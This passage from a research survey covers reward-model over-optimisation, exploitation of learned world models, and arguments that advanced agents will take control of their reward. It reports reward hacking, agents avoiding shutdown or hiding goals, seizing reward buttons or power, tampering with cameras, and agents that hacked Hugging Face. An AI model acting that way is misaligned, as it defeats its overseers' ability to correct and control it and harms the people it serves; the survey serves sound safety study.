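Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in this case means halving them all. This removes the average disappointment but doesn't change which output is chosen, because halving every score preserves their order. The adjustment can change the choice if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, an output that scores 3 with an error variance of 3 has an expected true value of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. An output that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1, so it is the better choice. The same curse affects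 agents that plan with a learned world model, because errors in the model's predictions can make a bad plan look good.

### When more selection makes things worse

If the errors are normal and independent of true value, a larger n increases the disappointment but still improves the result. The last column of the table adds an invented fault in which the reward model gives 1 output in 1,000 a score of exactly 10, regardless of its quality.

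| Outputs (n) | Winner's average predicted value, no fault | Winner's average true value, no fault | Winner's average true value, with fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The fault raises the average size of the reward model's errors only from 0.80 to 0.81. But a batch of 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of containing at least one with a faulty score, and that output will almost certainly be selected. As the batch grows, the true value of the selected output peaks at a little over 100 outputs and then falls back to that of a random choice.

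Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, raising the score threshold for selecting outputs eventually returns the selected outputs' average true value to the average for all outputs. This happens because an extreme score is then far more likely to come from a very large error than from high quality.

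*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n under several kinds of error when true values have an upper limit. With independent normal errors, the true value of the selected output approaches the best possible value as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off above the average, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average. Even unlimited selection does not end up worse than a random choice in any of these cases.

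Choosing the highest-scoring of n outputs (best-of-n) can give worse results as n grows if the size of the reward model's errors depends on an output's true value. Gui and colleagues proved that if the errors are normally distributed but vary most for the worst outputs, best-of-n eventually selects the worst outputs. In one of their simulations with such errors, true value fell as n grew even though the reward model had a ranking accuracy of 83%. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs but makes large, unbiased errors about middling ones, so the highest scores go to middling outputs.

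### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how far selection can go before true reward starts to fall. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised the outputs of GPT-3 models for proxy reward, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold reward.

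To measure how far each method had moved from the original policy π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero if the new policy π gives every output its original probability, and large if π favours outputs that π₀ would rarely produce. For best-of-n, the formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.6 for 100 outputs and 5.9 for 1,000.

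Gold reward first rose and then fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope α − 2βd is zero, and falls back to zero at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 outputs per prompt. It falls back to zero at a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion outputs per prompt. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original policy because each update builds on the last.

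Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, so KL divergence cannot be used to compare how hard the two methods optimise.

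Independent normal errors could not have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found mostly light tails, so they suspect, but did not test, that the errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models depended on the outputs' true value.

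Output quality can also fall with too much optimisation when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4 to judge the outputs. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

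In the 2022 experiments, the gold model's scores counted as the truth by definition, so the curves do not reflect errors in human judgement, such as the evaluators' mistake about the robot hand.

### What theory proves about proxies

When all policies are compared, an informative proxy is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense only if it ranks them in the same order as the true reward does. Restricting the comparison to policies with near-optimal proxy scores does not relax this requirement.

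Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies can make a proxy unhackable. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no combination of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much.

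Best-of-n with a limit on n also gives a finite set of policies, one for each value of n. Average proxy reward rises with n, so the proxy is unhackable on this set exactly when average true reward never falls as n increases to the limit. A reward model can meet this condition and still fail at a larger n.

*Correlated Proxies* requires only that a proxy correlate with true reward on the states and actions that a base policy normally produces. This is easier to satisfy, but a correlation, like an average error, mostly reflects ordinary outputs. Gui and colleagues use a standard identity to show why this matters for best-of-n:

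V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

If a reward model scores n outputs and the highest-scoring one is selected, the average true value of the selected output is V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du. Here u is an output's rank by predicted reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true value at that rank. The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ gives more weight to the top ranks as n increases. At n = 64, the selected output comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%. A reward model that is accurate about the other 99% can therefore still select a bad output almost half the time.

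The identity also implies that the winner's true value can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring outputs are worse on average than some lower-scoring ones. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order has no effect.

### Tests of newer reward models

Gui and colleagues looked for such a fall in a public set of answers released in 2024. The set has 32 answers per prompt and covers mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. They tested 13 reward models on each of these five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by predicted reward were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming.

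One of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2, and by n = 32 the share of correct programs had fallen by 6 percentage points. Three others lowered the share of correct programs as soon as there was more than one to choose from. With 32 programs, InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B lowered it by about 17 points each, and the much larger Nemotron-340B lowered it by about 8.

One of the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues had sampled was also a Starling 7B model, and its scores on ordinary text looked light-tailed. Light-tailed scores therefore don't guarantee good selection. Gui and colleagues also found that the spread of the top scores did not help predict which reward models would benefit from a limit on n. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well as their own measure of the top-scoring answers, so it was a good warning sign in these tests, even though average accuracy doesn't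 guarantee good selection in theory.

They also tried larger values of n on two sets of mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem and four reward models. Results did not reliably fall when the reward models saw both the question and the answer. When the Tulu reward model saw only the answer, results on one set peaked at n = 4 and then fell 6 points by n = 256. The fall was much smaller and no longer statistically reliable when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format, so the change of format may have caused much of it.

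These results suggest that over-optimisation occurs only with certain tasks and reward models. But the public set predates the newest reward models, and 32 answers are too few to reliably reveal a fault that appears once in a thousand.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of comparison data can support. In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons, and with KL divergence limited to K, the gain in true reward is at most about

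σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of m normal draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above average. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling.

They tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

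Reward models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025) than on its predecessor, and their scores on it correlated strongly with best-of-n results. Accuracy matters less directly when the reward model is used for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proved that an accurate reward model can make policy-gradient training very slow if it gives nearly the same reward to most of the policy's outputs. A less accurate reward model that separates those outputs more widely can raise true reward faster. Best-of-n would not have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

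### Limiting the search

Developers commonly add a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so that training maximises

E[r̂] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the original model, whose outputs the reward model is more likely to judge correctly. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The policy stayed closer to the original model, but its gold reward at any given KL divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

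Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces outputs with predicted reward above t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises this probability to 1/t increases average predicted reward by about 1 or more. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006 for t = 1,000 and 0.00001 for t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore gain predicted reward with almost no penalty by very occasionally producing a worthless output with an extremely high score.

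The proof shows that such policies exist but does not show that training would find them. Putting an upper limit on reward would rule them out but can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were capped.

Stopping early requires knowing when true reward has peaked, which the predicted reward does not show. Gui and colleagues used answers already marked right or wrong to choose a limit on n, then tested the limit on other answers. This limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations, but by less than 1 point across all 65, compared with always choosing from 32 answers. A softer rule that sometimes picks lower-ranked answers did about as well.

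Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL limit grow with log(pM). Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, this would let n grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Their result does not give a safe value of n for any particular reward model.

### Improving the predictions

Another remedy is to average the predictions of several reward models, known as an ensemble. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, usually with three. Averaging helps less when the models make the same mistakes. In the worked case with n = 100, averaging four reward models with independent errors would cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25 and raise the winner's expected true value from 1.77 to 2.24. If half the error variance were common to all four, the expected true value would rise to 1.97. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, and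 *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection from ensembles as partial.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also indicate which predictions are uncertain, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes in its survey of remedies. Pessimistic methods give less weight to high predicted rewards that may be unreliable. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) developed a pessimistic alternative to best-of-n. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), that method's guarantee assumes that the predicted rewards have a low average squared error on the original model's outputs. A low average error can therefore support a guarantee for a more cautious rule, though not for best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes another pessimistic method, which uses a single reward model without retraining it.

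Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, which prevented the endless rallies in Pong. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning by assuming that α and β stay constant and that the distances from successive rounds add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would then add βd log k to the final gold reward, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. This would reduce the losses from moving beyond the reward model's training data, but not those from independent noise.

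New comparisons mostly cover the current policy's behavior, so a reward model trained on them may not work for another policy. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that some learned reward functions could not train a new policy from scratch. Tests on the original policy may miss this failure.

More comparisons or more reward models would not have corrected the mistake about the robot hand if every evaluator had seen the same misleading view. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

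## Planning inside a learned world model, 2018 to 2026

Best-of-n selection compares outputs that already exist. A robot or a game-playing program usually has to choose before it can see the results of its actions, so it needs a world model to predict them. The search can then exploit errors in both the predicted results and the predicted rewards.

### One planning cycle

The planner starts by encoding what it has observed as a list of numbers, z₀, which represents the current situation. It then considers a sequence of actions. For each action, the world model predicts the next internal state and a reward predictor estimates the reward. The value function covers the reward after the last imagined state. A sequence of H actions gets the score

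r̂(z₀, a₀) + γ r̂(z₁, a₁) + … + γ^(H−1) r̂(z_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + γ^H V(z_H)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, V is the estimated value and z₁ to z_H are the imagined states. The planner carries out only the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the result, encodes the new situation and plans again, so it can use each new observation to correct earlier errors.

Suppose a cleaning robot looks two steps ahead with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 (the numbers are invented). If it cleans the open floor, it predicts rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, followed by a value of 2. The score is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.57. If it moves a chair first, it predicts rewards of 0 and 0.2, followed by a value of 5. The score is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.23, so the robot moves the chair. Of those 4.23 points, 4.05 come from the estimated value of a situation the robot has not yet reached.

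With four possible actions, there are more than a million ten-step sequences. Many planners deal with this by using the cross-entropy method, which samples some sequences at random, keeps the best few, samples new ones that resemble them, and repeats.

### What MuZero, Dreamer and V-JEPA 2 select for

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans its moves in Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. It searches a tree of imagined moves and spends most of the search on those with high predicted reward and value. Training shapes its internal states to predict reward, value and the moves the search will favour, but they need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen.

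The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, compare imagined futures during training instead. A policy trains on experience generated by the world model to increase predicted reward plus value. When the agent acts, the policy outputs an action without search. The third version, from 2023, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to collect them from recorded play, without practising in the game.

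V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, plans without a reward signal. Meta first trained it to predict video, then trained a version for robot arms on about 62 hours of robot recordings. A user gives this version an image of the desired result. The planner encodes the image and searches for the actions that minimise the distance between this encoding and the encoding of the predicted final state.

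| System | What it selects for | When it compares imagined futures |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Predicted reward plus estimated value | Before each move |
| Dreamer | Predicted reward plus estimated value | While training its policy |
| V-JEPA 2 | Closeness to an encoded image of the goal | Before each action |

A planner that uses no reward signal can still register success without completing its task. V-JEPA 2's goal is an encoded image, so a photograph of the finished task held in front of the camera could in principle satisfy it, just as a delusion box satisfied Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent. Hibbard's remedy for false inputs is to score the agent's beliefs about the world. This would be hard to apply to MuZero, because nothing in its training encourages its internal states to represent parts of the world that don't help to predict reward, value or moves.

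### A controller that exploited its imagined game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned copy of a video game based on Doom. In the real game, monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The controller had only 1,088 weights, compared with about 1.7 million in the second network. An evolutionary algorithm tried many settings of the controller's weights and favoured those that kept the player alive longest in the imagined game.

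In early runs, the controller found how to move so that, in some games, the imagined monsters never shot at all. If a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. The real game has no such loopholes. The controller could find them more easily because its inputs included the second network's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to a game engine's internal memory.

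They then varied the randomness of the imagined game, using a setting called the temperature. The table gives the average number of steps survived and the spread between games.

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
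| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in the imagined game but slightly worse than random play in the real one.

The second network gives probabilities to distinct outcomes, such as a monster shooting or not shooting, and a higher temperature makes the less likely ones more common. For example, a shot with a probability of 10% at a temperature of 1 has a probability of about 13% at 1.15 and about 1 in 3.5 billion at 0.1. At 0.1, the imagined monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, so the controller could get a high score without exploiting anything and had no fireballs to learn to dodge.

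Randomness also makes tricks less reliable. The trick of making a fireball vanish works only if the model responds in a particular way, and at higher temperatures its response keeps changing. Dodging works against a much wider range of responses. But at a temperature of 1.30, the imagined game was so difficult that the controller learned less, and its real score fell. Finding the best temperature required tests in the real game, because scores in the imagined game were highest at 0.10.

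In a separate driving game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller on rewards from the game itself, so it could not earn reward by exploiting errors in the world model. They used the model only to give the controller extra information, which raised its average score from 632 to 906.

### Accurate models that choose badly

A more accurate world model would seem to be the obvious remedy, but the usual measure of accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model chooses actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training and planning optimise different quantities:

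training: argmax over θ of Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

planning: argmax over actions of E[Σ r(s, a)]

In the first line, θ stands for the model's weights, and p_θ(s′ | s, a) is the probability the model gave to the state that followed. Training counts every recorded step equally, but a plan's success may depend on a few steps.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot called the half cheetah. They measured each model's accuracy, then the reward a planner earned with it. Planners tended to earn more reward with more accurate models when accuracy was measured on data from expert behaviour, but accuracy and reward had no clear relationship when the data covered the full range of states.

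They also took a model that earned a reward of 176 on the cart task and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its weights, to lower the reward without lowering the model's accuracy on recorded data. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy score rose slightly. Most of the damage came from one point in the plan, where a small change in the model led to a very different action. The experiment shows that a model can be accurate on recorded data and still lead to poor plans, but not that ordinary training often produces such models. The results for the ordinarily trained models are better evidence that the problem arises in practice.

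Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data close to the best path through the task. This helped when there was little data, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. If the data stayed too close to that path, the planner did worse because the model could not handle small departures from it. MuZero addresses the same mismatch by training its model to predict the quantities the planner uses.

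### Rewards for states that cannot occur

An imperfect world model also creates a problem for the reward predictor. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates it with a simple shooting game. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired and earns 10 points for hitting a target, or 20 for hitting it in the middle. The picture of the explosion shows how large the reward is. The example model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. For one pixel, the patch is too small to include the bullet, so the model draws an explosion that could never appear in the real game.

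No record of real play can show what reward this image should get, because the image is impossible. If the reward predictor gives it 0, firing seems to lose a point and gain nothing, so the planner will not fire. Even a reward function that is right about every possible image could give this one any value. The most useful value is 20, since the bullet would have hit the middle of the target.

Talvitie's solution is to compare rewards rather than images. Suppose the real game and the model start from the same state and receive the same actions. After t steps, the game is in state sₜ and the model imagines state zₜ. The average error in the planner's value estimates over T steps is then at most

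Σ γ^(t−1) E| R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ) |, for t = 1, …, T

where R is the real reward and R̂ the predicted one. The bound can be small even if zₜ looks nothing like sₜ, as long as the reward predictor gives zₜ the reward that the real action earned. This suggests a way to train the predictor, which is to run the model alongside the game and label each imagined state with the reward received at the same step. In Talvitie's tests, this could improve performance dramatically when the model was flawed. The proof requires a game without randomness, and imagined actions chosen without regard to the state.

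These results complicate current-reward-function optimisation, because keeping the reward function fixed does not determine how the agent should value impossible states. Talvitie's training method has its own weakness here because its labels are observed rewards. If the agent's experience included tampering, the predictor would learn to predict reward for tampering too.

### Pessimism and its price

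Instead of trying to correct every error, a planner can avoid the places where errors are likely. Pessimistic methods replace the predicted reward with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model might be about the result of action a in state s, and λ scales the penalty. One way to estimate u is to measure the disagreement within an ensemble of world models. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, applied this kind of penalty to agents that learn only from recorded data. If the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the model's errors, a plan's penalised score is a lower bound on its expected reward.

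Suppose a planner scores each plan by its predicted reward minus λ times its uncertainty. A familiar plan has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while an unusual plan has a predicted reward of 14 and an uncertainty of 3. With λ = 1, the scores are 9.5 and 11, so the planner chooses the unusual plan. With λ = 2, they are 9 and 8, so it chooses the familiar one. The choice switches at λ = 1.6. The unusual plan may depend on a model error, like the vanishing fireballs, or it may really earn a reward of 14. The penalty is the same in both cases, so a λ large enough to rule out the plan in the first case also rules it out in the second.

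The penalty also depends on a good estimate of uncertainty. As with reward models, if the members of an ensemble share a mistake, u will be low where it should be high. Ha and Schmidhuber likewise judged that models with uncertainty estimates reduce exploitation but don't fully solve it.

Pessimism does not protect against a reward that measures the wrong thing. A cleaning robot may be able to predict with near certainty what its camera will show once a picture is in front of it, so the uncertainty penalty for that plan would be close to zero. An agent that exploits an error in its world model gets no real reward, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller showed, so further experience can correct the error. If the error is in the reward function, however, exploiting it does bring real reward, and a better world model makes the agent better at it. Reward errors are central to the dispute over proposals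 to build general agents this way.

### LeCun's fixed cost and learned critic

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, sketched a general agent that plans with a learned world model. The agent minimises predicted cost, which is equivalent to maximising predicted reward. An "intrinsic cost" module scores the discomfort of a current or imagined state. Engineers fix this module in advance, and neither learning nor outside interference may change it. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, much as a value function predicts future reward.

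LeCun suggested that the fixed module might include curiosity and equivalents of pain and hunger, such as mechanical overload or a low battery. It might also include social drives, such as finding human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant.

This is a form of current-reward-function optimisation because the fixed module scores imagined states. But fixing the module rules out the kind of correction the user made in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, so the engineers would need to get the module right the first time.

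Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows how to design drives that keep such an agent under human control. Some of the drives LeCun suggests work against that control. If an agent wants to keep its battery charged and thinks people might refuse to charge it, it has a reason to take control of its own power supply. Drives to avoid pain and satisfy curiosity give it similar reasons. Removing these drives would not be enough. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives it reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

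The social drives are meant to counteract this, but LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his version, people rate video frames by whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze it and install it in the cost module. An agent might get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also find strange video textures that the network wrongly gave very high scores.

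The critic could also fail, because it would have to evaluate plans unlike any the agent had tried. In both cases, the planner's search will tend to find the situations where the network is wrong.

A commenter on the essay objected that the cost module would receive the agent's internal representation of the world rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce one of the problems but said people would then have to label representations they could not easily interpret. The representations would also keep changing as the agent learned, while the cost module stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues had warned of the same mismatch for reward functions that score belief states. Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning so that people could keep up, but this would limit one of the abilities the design is supposed to provide.

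Penalising unfamiliar plans would make the networks' mistakes harder to exploit. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the most obvious versions to severely impair the agent's ability to learn new things and do research. Such a penalty would also conflict with LeCun's curiosity drive, which rewards the agent for entering new situations.

### Rewards that adapt to the user

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton propose agents that learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human text (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025). The agents' rewards would come from measurable quantities in the world, such as profit, exam results, energy use or heart rate.

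Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine measures according to what the user wants, because a single fixed measure would not suit an assistant with many users. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on an exam score for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users could also report how satisfied they were. The agent would optimise the chosen measures, while a second process adjusted the network to improve this feedback.

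Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that an agent could score well on every proposed reward by dangerous means. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. It could improve a Spanish score by bribing the examiner. Adjusting the mixture of measures does not help if a capable agent could exploit every mixture available. If the overall goal is the user's satisfaction, the agent can pressure or manipulate the user, which is again the problem of influenceable rewards.

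Developers currently deal with such behaviour by turning the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time and then to fail, because an agent that plans well enough will find ways to avoid being switched off, perhaps by hiding its goal until nobody can stop it. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce this risk but give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. A planner's learned values also may not match the reward at all.

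One commenter on the essay was more optimistic, arguing that reward hacking makes AI systems less useful as well as less safe, so developers might have to solve it before they could build very capable agents. Byrnes replied with the example of an agent whose task is to earn a billion dollars. Its owner presses a reward button only after checking that the money is really there. Such an agent could be highly profitable without caring about anyone's welfare, and the arrangement would work until the agent could seize the button. The example assumes that the agent can learn from very rare rewards and that people can check the result. Byrnes thinks people often cannot check the results of AI safety research.

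Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, extends the argument to any general agent that chooses its actions mainly by reinforcement learning or planning. Byrnes considers language models largely outside its scope because their behaviour comes mostly from imitating human text. Byrnes also argues that understanding its designers' intentions would not make an agent share them, and that it would still optimise the reward function as written. This is a response to the common objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would understand what its designers meant.

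The evidence for the argument comes mostly from small systems. In one example from the 2026 essay, a program won at noughts and crosses on an unlimited board by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. Such cases show that search finds unintended routes to reward, but not that a planner will become capable enough to use similar routes against people. The argument also doesn't prove that no safe reward exists. Byrnes thinks one probably does, because the human brain also learns from reward and plans, and many people are kind. The challenge to LeCun, Silver and Sutton is to write down a particular cost or reward function and explain why pursuing it would be safe.

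### The designers' answers

LeCun disputes how dangerous such agents would be. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. Byrnes's argument does not depend on such a drive, because an agent could seek control simply to keep its cost low. LeCun has also written that alignment will be manageable, and that claims about it are speculation until somebody has a design for human-level AI.

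LeCun gave a more practical answer in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Yann LeCun has ‘zero concerns’ about human extinction*. Asked about recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, LeCun called them "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what they were told, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were badly designed. This makes safety depend on containment. Byrnes accepts that containment has worked for game-playing programs, whose developers can fix each exploit as it appears, but does not expect it to work against agents that can plan creatively in the real world. The disagreement is partly about whether engineers can keep improving containment as fast as agents improve at planning.

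Silver takes the problem more seriously. In a podcast answer that Byrnes quotes, he did not claim to have a solution and said that an enormous amount of research was still needed. But he suggested that adaptive rewards could make agents safer. In his example, an agent told to make paperclips would notice when it was causing people distress and change its aim before it covered the world with paperclips. This works if the agent treats distress as evidence that its aim is wrong. If it is rewarded for reducing signs of distress, it could also increase its reward by suppressing the signs without relieving the distress.

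Sutton questions whether people need to control the goals of AI. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a 2023 panel that letting AI systems set their own goals need not be catastrophic, since people with different goals manage to live together. Byrnes objects that such cooperation lasts only while both sides benefit, and points to the European colonists who broke their treaties with Native Americans. Sutton's comparison also depends on the parties having roughly similar power, which may not be true of people and much more capable machines.

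### The programmes in 2026

All three researchers are now pursuing these ideas at new companies. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is building world models at AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He regards large language models as a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and has since hired several of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will train its systems on Google's cloud service.

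Richard Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations for as long as it runs. If they are right, a world model will always contain errors that a planner can exploit, no matter how much the model is trained.

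## The argument that advanced agents will take control of their reward, 2022

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that experience of where its reward comes from would lead a sufficiently advanced agent away from what its designers intended, even though further experience usually helps an agent correct its world model. The agent would discover that it can get reward by controlling the signal, and would then defend that control against anyone who might interfere.

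Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent would come to believe that a delusion box was likely. The 2022 argument is meant to explain how an agent could reach such a belief on its own.

### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the world is. The box is always right, so nobody has to choose a proxy. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect its reward.

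At least two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed. One is that its reward is the number on the box, and the other is that its reward is the number the camera sees. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the first the distal model (far from the agent) and the second the proximal model (near the agent). If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so the agent can't tell from past rewards which hypothesis is right.

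The agent can test the two hypotheses with a piece of paper. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent holds a paper marked "1" in front of the camera. The reward should be 0.6 under the box hypothesis and 1 under the camera hypothesis. The agent receives 1, so it rejects the box hypothesis. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees.

The test could not have favoured the box, because information about the agent's goal always arrives through some physical channel, and the hypothesis that reward is whatever comes through that channel fits any observation the agent could make. The same problem arises if a person types in the rewards. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent gets reward when its camera detects a smiling human, so it glues a photograph of one to the lens.

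### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, paraphrased here in the paper's order:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human.
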